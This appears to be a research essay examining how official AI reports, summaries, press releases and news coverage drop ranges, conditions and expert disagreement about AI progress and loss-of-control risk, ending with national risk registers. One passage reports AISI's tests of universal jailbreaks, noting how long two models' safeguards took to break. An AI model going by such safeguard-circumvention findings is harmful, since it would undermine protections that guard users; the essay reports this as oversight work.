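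Tucker and colleagues complained more broadly that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but its report presents a smoothed version of both. The economics section partly answers this. They also objected that the panel warned against relying on developers' own assessments and then relied on evidence from developers or groups close to them, such as METR's doubling time for task length. This is fair for many benchmark scores but less so for METR's trend, since METR runs its own tests. They proposed using calibrated language for confidence and uncertainty. This would have helped most with the list of trajectories, where the panel would have had to decide how likely "exponential acceleration" was.

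### Ownership against control

Supporters of government approval argue that it makes a report harder to ignore. A minister whose delegates accepted every line can't easily dismiss the summary as some professors' opinion, and negotiators from different countries can start from the same text. The UN report shows the weakness of author control. Its disclaimer states that it represents the views of neither the UN nor any government, so any of them can use just the parts they like.

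The record gives this argument only modest support. In January 2026, the US announced that it would leave the IPCC, after decades of approving its summaries. It also withheld its name from an AI report, but it had never approved that report's text. Perhaps approval delayed the break with the IPCC or gives the US more to lose by leaving, and other governments still treat IPCC summaries as common ground. But the American case suggests that a government can give up its ownership of an approved report whenever it wants.

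Approval also takes time, and AI figures go out of date quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations article attributes the IPCC's long cycles to its layers of review by governments and experts, and says approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A year's delay matters little to an estimate of warming by 2100, but if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, a year-old figure for it would be three to eight times too low on the day of publication. The UN panel's four months were enough to produce a current report but probably not enough to check its summary against its chapters.

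The case for author control is that experts who answer to no government can keep an unwelcome claim and its caveats. Sometimes they did. Bengio's note on OpenAI's o3 model, in which he admitted that he had underestimated progress, would have been hard to negotiate among 30 governments in a few weeks. But other qualifications disappeared even without government control. Between two editions under the same Chair, the range for training compute went from "40 to 100" to "roughly 100x". The 2026 chapter summary left out the success rate, and the UN's left out the word "roughly". Ordinary shortening is enough to explain these omissions without political pressure, and author control doesn't prevent it.

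Governments could have some ownership of a report without negotiating each sentence if they agreed in advance on how it must present projections. They could require, for example, that each projection include a range, a success rate where relevant, and the period of data behind it. Authors would then fill in the numbers without needing approval. Officials are less likely to fight over such a rule than over a particular forecast, because they agree to the rule before they know whose interests the numbers will suit. The IPCC's scales for likelihood and confidence already work this way.

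### What unpublished drafts conceal

Mach and colleagues could measure the effect of approval because the IPCC publishes drafts of its reports along with reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. Most drafts and comments for the AI Safety Report and the UN report are unpublished, so anyone studying them usually has to infer from the finished texts how hedges changed during drafting.

Readers can infer some things about how a report was drafted from its finished text. If a qualification appears in a chapter but not in the summary of the same edition, someone left it out of the summary, by accident or on purpose. A difference between two editions is weaker evidence, because the authors may have changed their minds. When the January 2025 edition of the AI Safety Report replaced a range for compute with a single figure, the writers may have had better data, a reviewer may have found the range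 confusing, or an editor may have needed a shorter sentence. The evidence is weakest when a hedge appears in no published version, since perhaps nobody ever proposed it.

The same gap prevents outsiders from checking the claim that governments had no influence, though it may well be true of every sentence about AI trends. Tucker and colleagues asked the UN panel to publish summaries of its meetings and its responses to expert feedback. The AI Safety Report's secretariat already collects the advisory panel's comments, so it could publish them with the Chair's replies once each edition is out. It could omit names if nominees would otherwise hold back. Readers could then see whether a nominee asked for a wider range and how the Chair replied.

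## What does "experts disagree" tell the reader?

Most comments on drafts are unpublished, so readers learn about expert disagreement from what the drafters chose to report. Some drafters refer to unnamed groups, such as "many experts". Others give a range of dates, a survey result or the reasons on each side. These statements often concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. They also often concern the danger that people could lose control of very capable systems.

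The table traces six such statements in the UK's 2023 papers to the evidence in their footnotes and notes.

| Statement | Paper | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| The median researcher gives human-level AI a "greater than 10% chance" by 2035 | Main paper | Three surveys with 296 to 734 respondents |
| "Many, if not most" other researchers do not expect it within twenty years | Main paper | A survey that asked for no dates, and one opinion article |
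| Researchers show "widespread divergence of opinion" on AGI | Annex A | The same opinion article |
| AGI will arrive between 2025 and 2070, or never | Annex A | Conversations with experts |
| "Many experts" think loss of control very unlikely | Main paper | An opinion article by two authors |
| "Many experts" think it a real possibility | Main paper | Two named scientists and a public statement |

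### A disagreement that may not exist

The UK government's main paper gives the survey result for 2035, then introduces the doubters with "however" and calls them "other" researchers. This looks like a dispute between two groups, but one person can hold both views. If human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving in the 12 years to 2035, and the yearly chance stays constant, the chance over twenty years is

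1 − 0.9^(20/12) ≈ 16%

Someone who gives it a 16% chance does not expect it to happen. Even a researcher who gave it a 25% chance by 2035 would reach only 38% by 2043.

The drafters cited two sources for the doubters, and neither supports the claim about dates. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports survey answers from 327 people, about 5% of the active authors in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey had no question about when AGI would arrive. Of the respondents, 58% agreed that understanding AGI's development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field. Yet the main paper adds that "many, if not most" researchers "do not agree that it is a concern". The survey supports "many", since 42% disagreed, but not "most".

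The other source is Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, a 2022 opinion article. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) cites only this article for its claim of a "widespread divergence of opinion". In the article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that human-level AI was "likely decades away", but he gave no count of other people's views. He also complained that a large part of the research community failed to see why basic research was crucial, which gives little reason to think that most researchers agreed with him.

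The claim about dates was probably still true, and Annex A, part of the same package, contains better evidence for it. According to the annex, estimates from surveys between 2011 and 2022 of the year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2040 to 2068. Most of that range is later than 2043, so the typical respondent to many of those surveys probably did not expect such AI within twenty years.

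The two papers also report different points from similar forecasts. "Greater than 10% by 2035" makes human-level AI sound closer than "50% by 2040 to 2068" does. A minister deciding when to start preparing needs both numbers, but neither paper gives both.

The main paper's text says the surveys "have been critiqued" but leaves the reason to a footnote: only 17% to 20% of the people invited replied. In the survey with the 17% response rate, at least half of those who replied presumably gave a chance above 10%. With no assumption about the people who didn't reply, the share of everyone invited who held that view could be anywhere from about 9% to 92%, though this range is a worst case. The footnote also reports that the teams behind the other two surveys looked for signs of response bias and found nothing significant.

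### Dates from 2025 to never

For Annex A, officials consulted more than 50 experts and reported that their dates for a first AGI ranged "from 2025 to 2070 to never". A note makes no claim that the sample is representative but says the range "effectively highlights the current level of uncertainty". The range shows that some experts hold extreme views, but not whether one person or twenty answered "never".

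The width of such a range also depends on how many people the officials asked. Suppose one researcher in 20 thinks AGI is impossible. A team that interviews ten researchers at random has a 40% chance of meeting at least one who does, and a team that interviews 50 has a 92% chance. More interviews can widen the range but never narrow it, whereas an error bar usually narrows as the sample grows.

Experts may not be giving the same kind of answer. Several people at leading AI companies considered some form of AGI "a possibility" within five to ten years, but someone could call an event with a 5% chance a possibility.

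The team could have described the middle of the range as well as its ends. Annex A reports that "the balance of opinion" among the experts was that open-source models would not catch up with those of the leading companies. A similar phrase about AGI would have been more informative than the two most extreme dates.

Annex A is more helpful on whether today's methods can lead to AGI, because it gives reasons. Some experts thought that more compute, data and money would continue to deliver breakthroughs with existing model designs. Others thought that scaling has limits and that keeping up the pace would take better designs, algorithms and hardware. Still others held views in between. Readers can test these positions against later events. For instance, if larger models stopped improving until developers changed the design, that would favour those who predicted limits.

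The UK government's advisers also warned that many experts who claim AGI is imminent have a commercial interest in it. They judged this "highly likely" (80–90% on the annex's probability yardstick) to influence what industry figures say in public and in private. Earlier in the annex, however, they noted that people inside AI companies may know more than outsiders about the next generation of models. The best-informed experts may therefore also have the strongest reasons to exaggerate. Seven of the 50 people named in the acknowledgements worked for Google DeepMind. Officials could have printed separate ranges for company staff and everyone else, so that readers could decide how much to discount the company estimates.

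### "Many experts" on both sides

Annex A calls AI an existential risk if it could cause human extinction or the collapse of society. It says in the body that many experts consider this to have a "very low likelihood", with few plausible routes to it, but in the executive summary that many experts see it as "highly unlikely". "Highly unlikely" means 10–20% on the annex's own yardstick. Few of those experts can have meant a chance of at least one in ten. The change in wording probably seemed harmless to an editor, but it made a reassuring judgement into an alarming estimate.

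The main paper says there are "many experts" on both sides of the question of losing control. For the doubters, it cites one magazine article, which argues that attention should go to present harms. For the worried, it names Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and cites a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of three AI companies and over 100 AI professors. The signatures show that many people are worried, but not what share of the field they make up, because nobody counts the people who would have refused to sign. The two groups may overlap here too, since a scientist who puts the chance at 2% could call it both very low and a real possibility.

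In a survey that the drafters cited elsewhere, Michael and colleagues found that 36% of respondents thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some of those who disagreed commented that they would have accepted milder wording, so 36% probably understates how many were seriously concerned. Reporting that figure, along with the survey's sample and wording, would have been more informative than writing "many".

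### Three camps on loss of control

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the first version of the International AI Safety Report, gave a fuller account. It reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, others considered it likely, and a third group considered it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. It also recorded broad agreement that the AI systems of the time were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of this kind.

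The three camps differ about how much risk a society should accept, as well as about probability. Someone who calls the risk implausible and someone who calls it low-likelihood might both put it at 1% but disagree about whether 1% justifies expensive precautions. More evidence about AI would not settle that dispute about acceptable risk.

The interim report is most useful where it explains why the disagreement persists. Experts had no agreed method for assessing how likely loss of control was, or when AI might become capable enough for it. A minister can infer that another expert meeting is unlikely to produce a consensus. The report adds that, if the risk is large, dealing with it could require fundamental progress on technical problems, so waiting for agreement could delay that progress.

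Another reason for the disagreement appears in techUK's *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, a summary by the technology trade association. Researchers' views on the risks differed partly because they expected society to take different precautions, with different success. Suppose two experts agree that the chance of losing control is 1% with strong precautions and 20% without them. One thinks strong precautions 90% likely, and the other thinks them 10% likely. Their overall estimates are

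0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.1%

The experts' estimates differ sixfold, although they agree completely about the technology. A government should know this because governments can influence the precautions. Separate estimates for each case would be more useful to it than a note that experts disagree.

The January 2025 edition kept the three camps but described the third as seeing a "modest-likelihood" risk instead of a low one. It also helpfully limited the disagreement to "the next several years", since a chance of losing control means little without a time period. But it doesn't define "modest", so readers can't tell whether experts had become more worried or only the wording had changed. In the same edition, Bengio wrote on behalf of the contributors that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". That is candid, but it covers capabilities,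 risks and remedies together, so it doesn't help readers decide which claims to doubt.

Bengio and colleagues open the 2026 executive summary by grouping risks according to the evidence for them instead of by expert camp. Some risks are already causing documented harm, while others "remain more uncertain but could be severe". They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. This explains the decision policymakers face better than a list of camps does, but it doesn't show how expert opinion divides.

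The interim report contrasted experts who expected a slowdown with others who thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Only those who thought it likely contradicted the first group, because someone can expect a slowdown and still think extremely rapid progress is possible. The 2026 edition described three paths to 2030 but no longer showed which experts expected which path.

### What surveys add

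A survey can replace "many" with a number, provided readers know who answered and what they were asked. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published results in September 2026 that gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2042. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, surveyed its own panel in April and May 2026. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

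The 2042 and 2050 dates look eight years apart, but they answer different questions. The Institute's definition of AGI was demanding: AI had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its experts gave a median 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the date of 2050 applies only if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly

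0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

This is approximate, because medians from different questions don't multiply exactly. Still, the panel's overall chance must reach 50% later than 2050, so the gap between the two surveys is wider than it looks. A report that quoted "2050" without the condition would make these experts seem more confident than they were.

The wording of a survey question can change experts' forecasts by decades. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. The survey also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation fully, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of that by 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording rather than from what researchers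 know about AI.

The spread of forecasts matters as much as the midpoint. On the question about tasks, the combined forecast reached a 10% probability in 2027 but didn't reach 50% until 2047. The same survey also indicates the size of the UK's two groups of "many experts". Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

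A combined forecast can hide the disagreement a minister would most want to know about. If everyone on one panel gives AGI a 50% chance by 2042, while half of another panel is certain it will arrive by then and half is certain it won't, both panels average 50%. Members of the first panel agree that the evidence is inconclusive. On the second, at least half are badly wrong, and an official should find out why its members read the same evidence so differently. Reporting the range that covers the middle half of the answers would distinguish the two panels.

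### Whether to count heads

When a report describes two expert views without giving the share of experts who hold each, readers may assume an even split. On scaling, that assumption would have been far off, at least among NLP researchers. Only 17% of those surveyed by Michael and colleagues agreed that scaled-up versions of existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. Respondents' average guess of that figure was 47%, the largest error in the survey. If specialists can misjudge their own colleagues' views by 30 percentage points, officials who write "many, if not most" from a general impression can also misjudge how many experts hold a view.

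Head counts have their own problems. The survey's largest source of respondents was Twitter, and 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main association. A count also gives the same weight to someone who has studied a question for years and someone who has never thought about it. Michael and colleagues themselves cautioned that a majority vote cannot resolve these issues.

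Giving the reasons for each view makes up for some of this, because a reader can judge an argument regardless of how many people accept it. But a report that gives only reasons can make a view held by 17% look as common as its opposite. One more sentence in Annex A's passage on scaling could have added the survey result to the reasons, with a warning that the survey covered language researchers and asked a narrower question.

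### Whether policy should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan, who had commented on the UK's 2023 paper, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor object to using some of these numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that forecasters cannot calculate the chance that AI will cause human extinction because they have neither comparable past cases nor a tested theory. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry, as Grübler and Nakicenovic did, that a number makes that judgement look scientific.

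Forecasters with good records on other questions don't escape this objection, because the usual scoring rules barely punish mistakes about very small probabilities. Under the Brier score, giving 1% to an event whose true chance is 0.1% adds an expected error of

(0.01 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.00008

Giving 60% to an event whose true chance is 50% adds 0.01, over 100 times as much. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every remote danger tenfold and still have an excellent score.

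The estimates also vary too much to settle some decisions. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A precaution worth taking only if the risk is above 1% would be justified by the experts' median but not by the superforecasters'.

Forecasters answer that governments can't avoid such probabilities. A minister who rejects that precaution because of its cost is acting as if the chance were below 1%, even if nobody writes the number down, and other people can't challenge a number they never see. This is a good reason to state the assumption behind a decision, but it doesn't make the estimate more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, much like GO-Science's "low regret" measures. But a government considering a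 costly restriction that only a large risk would justify still needs an estimate of that risk.

Their objection is weaker for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because events will eventually test them, although people may still argue about whether a given system qualifies. For the risk of extinction, a report would do better to print both estimates, 3% and 0.38%, and say who gave each, than to combine them. An average would look like a finding and hide the eightfold gap, which shows a minister how little the experts can establish.

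## What is lost between a report and the press release or speech about it?

Most people who hear about an official AI report never read it. They learn its findings from a much shorter press release, news story or minister's speech. A reader can compare these texts by checking each version of a claim for five qualifications: a condition ("if the trend continues"), a range, an alternative outcome, a disagreement among experts and a time limit.

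The UK and international reports on AI trends left out many of these qualifications in their own summaries, before any press officer or minister was involved. A few of the omitted qualifications later appeared in a press release or speech.

### From the 2023 discussion paper to the headlines

The UK government's *Frontier AI* opens its chapter on future capabilities with a four-sentence summary. It states that rapid progress "will likely continue" because models show "predictable improvements" when developers give them more compute, more data and better algorithms. A later heading adds "for several years", but the summary gives no time limit.

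The summary leaves out the report's caveats about this claim: "predictable" applies mainly to next-word prediction, the pattern may not last, and growth in compute and data will probably need new approaches after 2030. It does mention possible unexpected new abilities and the debate about when advanced AI agents might arrive, but someone who reads only the summary won't learn that progress could slow down.

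The summary of the previous chapter is tilted in the same direction. It says AI's abilities "have appeared faster than we expected" but omits the areas where progress fell short of expert predictions.

The UK government's press release for the papers, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, reduces the outlook to half a sentence. On the day of publication, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, also presented the papers in a speech at the Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). The table shows how the claim that AI progress will continue appears in each of the four texts.

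| Text | Condition | Range | Alternative outcome | Disagreement | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter | More compute and data | None | Growth may need new approaches after 2030 | About sudden new abilities | "Several years" |
| Chapter summary | More compute and data, better algorithms | None | Unexpected new abilities | About when AI agents will arrive | None |
| Press release | None | None | A mention of the scenarios in Annex A | About the risks | "The coming years" |
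| Speech | None | None | None | About loss of control | None |

The press office had no ranges to drop, because the report's drafters had already left out the intervals in the research they cited.

The press release acknowledges "a range of views" about the risks. But it presents the pace of progress as settled, using the phrase "is expected to continue" without identifying who expects it. The firmest prediction in the release comes from Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, who said there was "no question" that AI "can and will transform the world for the better".

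Sunak also described the pace of AI progress without qualification, saying that every new wave "will become more advanced". He was much more careful about the danger that humanity could lose control of AI. He said this could happen "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", told people they did not need to be "losing sleep" over it "right now", and added that some experts think it will never happen. But he also quoted the 2023 statement in which hundreds of experts called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority.

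On this subject Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was more cautious than the discussion paper, which put "many experts" on each side and offered no judgement of its own. He called the danger unlikely, as Annex A had. His wording is still hard to use as an estimate, because advice about losing sleep tells people how to feel, and "right now" could mean either that the danger is small or that it is some years away. Sunak then argued that leaders should act "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", because the consequences would be serious. That argument is strong if the chance is 1% but weak if it is one in a billion, and he did not indicate which was closer to his view.

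Much of this care was missing from the news. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) turned a statement about priorities into one about the size of the risk. A danger that is a tenth as likely as another can deserve the same priority if it would do ten times the damage. The article also joined two of Sunak's sentences by replacing "And in the most unlikely but extreme cases" with an ellipsis, so that the risk of losing control directly followed a remark about criminals using AI.

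The Independent reported that Sunak didn't want to be "alarmist". It also quoted a government finding that there was too little evidence to rule out that future AI, if misaligned or poorly controlled, could pose an existential threat. But it omitted the view of many experts, reported in Annex A, that such a threat was very unlikely.

The IET, a professional body for engineers, ran a headline saying Sunak had warned of dangers to society "without regulation". In the speech, he said the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

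### A same-day warning about extrapolation

In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, called extrapolation "a very inexact process" with results "often no better than random". He concluded that people could gain little by thinking about long-term risks without supporting data.

The official texts needed a warning of this kind, since neither the press release nor the speech mentioned that the trends might end. But Tarassenko's version is too sweeping, because the error depends on how far ahead a forecast goes. For the doubling time of training compute, Sevilla and colleagues gave an interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months. After t months, the forecasts from the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of

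2^(t/5.0 − t/6.2)

which is 1.4 after one year and 25 after ten. If the trend holds, a one-year forecast is far better than random, while a ten-year forecast could be badly wrong.

His conclusion about long-term risks doesn't follow either. A poor forecast could be wrong in either direction, so it is no reason to think that a danger is small or distant. His recommendation to collect more data on the harms of existing systems is sensible however reliable the forecasts are.

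Some critics of the government's approach made claims as unqualified as those in the headlines. Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, told the University of Oxford that fears about existential risk were "misplaced" and that AI was several stages of development away from getting out of control. He gave no range or probability for that judgement.

### The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report

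The executive summary of the January 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, includes both of the report's main claims about the future: compute will grow 10,000-fold by 2030 if trends continue, and progress could occur at any of three speeds, from slow to extremely rapid.

The UK government's press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, omits the compute projection. It includes a weaker form of the second claim, that capabilities "could advance at varying speeds". This wording still allows for different rates of progress but leaves out the two extremes, slow and "extremely rapid". Slow progress might give a government a decade or more to respond, and "extremely rapid" progress only a few months, but readers can't infer that difference from "varying speeds".

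Dropping the compute projection was reasonable. The press office cut both the figure and its condition, so no reader was led to think that compute would definitely grow 10,000-fold. It also listed the speed of future progress among the questions needing more research, which is a fair summary of what the experts had said.

It was less careful about who the experts were, crediting the edition to "100 world-leading AI experts put forward by 30 countries". Governments and international organisations had nominated only the advisory panel, about a third of that number. The error greatly overstates the report's official backing.

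The ministers described AI's future mainly as a source of growth. Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, said without qualification that AI "will help us kickstart economic growth" and transform public services. He also sent the report to the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, with a letter that opens with the government's plans to speed up growth (Kyle, 2025). But he enclosed the whole report, so the committee could read its qualifications. Clara Chappaz, his French counterpart, praised the scientific work and said nothing about how fast AI would advance.

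TechRepublic's news story *U.K.'s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* said that cost and the supply of training data, chips and energy could limit progress. None of these limits is in the press release, so the reporter had presumably consulted the report.

### How half an hour became "multiple hours"

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote several summaries of different lengths for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The table shows how two claims appear in those summaries and in the press release from the report's Office of the Chair.

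| Text | Length of software tasks AI can complete | Progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter | About 25 minutes at 80% success, just over two hours at 50% | Shortages may slow it, and automated research may speed it up |
| List of key developments | About half an hour, "reliably" | Not mentioned |
| Executive summary | No figure | May slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate |
| Press release | "Multiple hours" | Not mentioned |

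The list of key developments uses the word "reliably" for an 80% success rate. At that rate, an agent given five half-hour tasks would be expected to complete all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%).

The press release then switches to the longer tasks, which AI completes about half the time, but gives no success rate. Each statement is defensible, because AI can complete "some" tasks of that length. But a journalist who compared the list with the press release would think one of them was wrong by a factor of four, when the list uses an 80% success rate and the press release uses 50%. At a 50% success rate, AI would complete five tasks in a row only 3% of the time. The press office kept a more general caution that performance is "jagged" and that AI still fails at some seemingly simple tasks.

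The press release omits the outlook to 2030, including all three possibilities. This is better than printing one forecast without the alternatives, but readers who see only a list of recent gains may assume the trend will continue. There was room for the outlook, since the Australian industry department's web page about the edition by Bengio and colleagues describes all three possibilities in one sentence.

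In the press release, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AI "will deliver better public services, new job opportunities and innovations". The executive summary reports that economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for lost ones, and that demand for early-career workers may be falling in some occupations. By saying "will", Narayan presents the optimists' view as fact. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was more guarded in a foreword to the edition, where he described methods for managing AI's risks as immature and noted "significant evidence gaps".

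The figures for training compute are a strange exception to the usual pattern, because the shorter text is more cautious. In the chapter, Bengio and colleagues wrote that compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and would be roughly 3,000 times today's level in 2030 if that continued. The box that opens the same section gives 125-fold growth by 2030 as possible without hard limits on energy, chips or data. The two figures match five years and three years of fivefold growth:

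5⁵ = 3,125 and 5³ = 125

The box doesn't explain the difference, which may come from a different starting point or an editing mistake. A minister who read the box and an adviser who read the chapter would have projections that differ by a factor of 25.

The box does include a range for training methods, which it says will probably use compute two to six times more efficiently each year. Over four years, those gains would multiply to 16 times at the low end and about 1,300 times at the high end. But the chapter gives the same range as an estimate of past improvement, from a single 2024 study, and adds that experts disagree about whether the gains will last. The box turns this estimate into a projection and omits the disagreement.

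Journalists did not always focus on the trends. The heise online article *AI Safety Report 2026* led with the finding that existing safety practices are insufficient. It also reported that AI-generated content matches human writing at changing people's minds, and kept the executive summary's important qualification that this finding comes from experiments.

### The AI Security Institute's trends report

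AISI called its eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks an upper bound in the body of its December 2025 report, but not in the executive summary or the UK government's announcement. AISI also cautioned in the introduction that the report "should not be read as a forecast". The executive summary left this warning out, but the government's announcement included a similar one. It stated that the report was "not a prediction about the future" or an assessment of real-world risks, because the results came from controlled tests.

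The AI Security Institute's short version of its report, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, adds that the trends are "not guaranteed to continue" but that people should take seriously the possibility that they will. This is the best one-sentence hedge in any of the short texts because it warns against both complacency and overconfidence. However, the post omits the doubling time, which is the figure readers are most likely to extrapolate. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives no trend figures that would need qualifying.

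"Not a prediction" is a weaker warning than "upper bound" because it doesn't indicate in which direction an extrapolation is likely to be wrong. A reader who sees that task length "is roughly doubling every eight months" will probably extend the trend anyway. Models could do tasks of about an hour in mid-2025. Two years later, they would reach eight-hour tasks at that rate, but 34-hour tasks at the rate AISI estimated two months after the report came out, one doubling every 4.7 months.

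The announcement also mistakenly understates AI's capability. AISI had tested a model that completed a task typically requiring over ten years of human experience, but the press office wrote "up to 10 years".

A finding about safeguards changed more as people repeated it. AISI's experts try to find "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. They compared two leading systems released six months apart, using only requests related to biological misuse. The first took ten minutes to break and the second more than seven hours. AISI warned that progress could look rapid or very slight depending on which systems and types of misuse it measured.

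The press office announced that the time "increased from minutes to several hours between model generations" and called this a 40-fold improvement. It noted that protection varied across companies but did not mention that the figure covered only one type of misuse. Computer Weekly then reported an increase "across multiple model generations", which presented a comparison of two systems as a trend.

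News coverage kept more of the uncertainty about the doubling time. DIGIT, a technology news site, kept both "some cyber tasks" and "roughly" from the announcement. Computer Weekly dropped "some" and "roughly" but wrote that task length "appears to be doubling". Neither outlet could have learned from the announcement that the figure was an upper bound.

### What research on health news has found

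*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) measured exaggeration in health news by comparing 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the journal articles they described and with 668 news stories. It counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated after such a release | News stories that exaggerated after other releases |
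|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims of cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

News stories were three to nine times as likely to contain exaggeration if the press release did. Many journalists seem to add little exaggeration themselves. The coverage of AISI's doubling time fits that pattern better than The Independent's ellipsis does.

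The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration. An exciting result might lead a press officer and a reporter to exaggerate independently. The study also used the journal article as the standard, so it would have missed any exaggeration already in the article. The AI comparisons have the same problem. For example, "will continue" was in the body of the 2023 discussion paper before any press officer repeated the idea.

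A study of press releases about medical trials suggests that a report's summary deserves the most attention. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) examined 70 press releases and found "spin", an emphasis on a treatment's benefits beyond what the trial had shown, in 47% of them. The conclusions of 40% of the articles' abstracts already contained spin, and press releases were more than five times as likely to contain it if the abstract did. An executive summary does much the same job as an abstract, and AISI's executive summary omitted the upper bound.

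These figures can't be applied directly to AI reports. None of the exaggerations in Sumner and colleagues' study involved a forecast, and leaving out a forecast's condition or time limit is a different error from making a false claim about cause. University press officers want coverage for a single study, while a government may also want to reassure the public, attract investment or justify a new institute, such as the one Sunak announced in his speech.

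### Whether short texts have to drop the hedges

Press officers can reasonably answer that one page can't include everything in a report of more than a hundred pages, and that a speech with five qualifications in every sentence would lose its audience. People who want the details can read the original.

A press release has fewer claims than a report because its writers select which ones to include, but that doesn't explain why the remaining claims lose their qualifications. Most of those qualifications were short. "As an estimated upper bound" is five words, and "about half the time" would have added four words to one of the six bullet points of findings in the 2026 press release. A press officer who has no room for a qualification can leave out the whole claim, as the UK government did with the 10,000-fold projection.

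Referring readers to the original report also does little to help, because few people follow such links. Budescu's team found the same with definitions of probability words. The 2026 press release for the International AI Safety Report linked to the report in its first paragraph only after an update.

There is also little evidence that caveats reduce news coverage. Sumner and colleagues found little sign that exaggerated press releases attracted more news stories. In a later randomised trial with UK press offices, *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues found no evidence that adding caveats to press releases reduced coverage.

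The defence is strongest for speeches, which people hear only once. A prime minister has to choose which claims to hedge, and Sunak hedged the one most likely to frighten people. That was sensible, but he could also have hedged his claim about pace by saying that AI would keep advancing quickly "for some years at least", as his officials had found likely. Speakers can also keep the qualification that would most change a listener's mind. For a claim about the length of tasks AI can complete, that would be the success rate, and for a claim about a danger such as losing control of AI, it would be the likelihood.

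None of the four press releases gives a range or an error bar for an AI trend. This shows a pattern, but four releases are too few to estimate how common it is. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of such press releases without a range or error bar could be as low as 47%, because at that share all four would still lack one about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). They are not a random sample. All four announced prominent reports, the UK government published three of the releases, and the fourth was for a report whose secretariat is based partly in a UK government institute. Measuring the share to within ten percentage points would take about 96 randomly chosen press releases, and at least two people should code each one independently with the same checklist.

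## How do national risk registers score advanced AI?

A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it prepares for. Officials who compile the UK's register must assign each risk one of five likelihood bands and one of five impact levels, which together determine its place on a 25-cell risk matrix. The 2026 edition covers 95 risks, from terrorist attacks to heavy snow, but does not include advanced AI. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-running challenge that builds up over time, and describes it in a separate document without a score.

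### How the UK scores a risk

The register is the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, the responsible department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The department then estimates the scenario's likelihood and impact. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), independently chaired panels of scientific and technical experts review the estimates.

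The levels in the table come from the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

| Level | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |

Each of the three middle likelihood bands covers a fivefold range, so a department only needs to know roughly how likely a scenario is. Officials consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services and the economy, and base the impact score on the most severe consequences.

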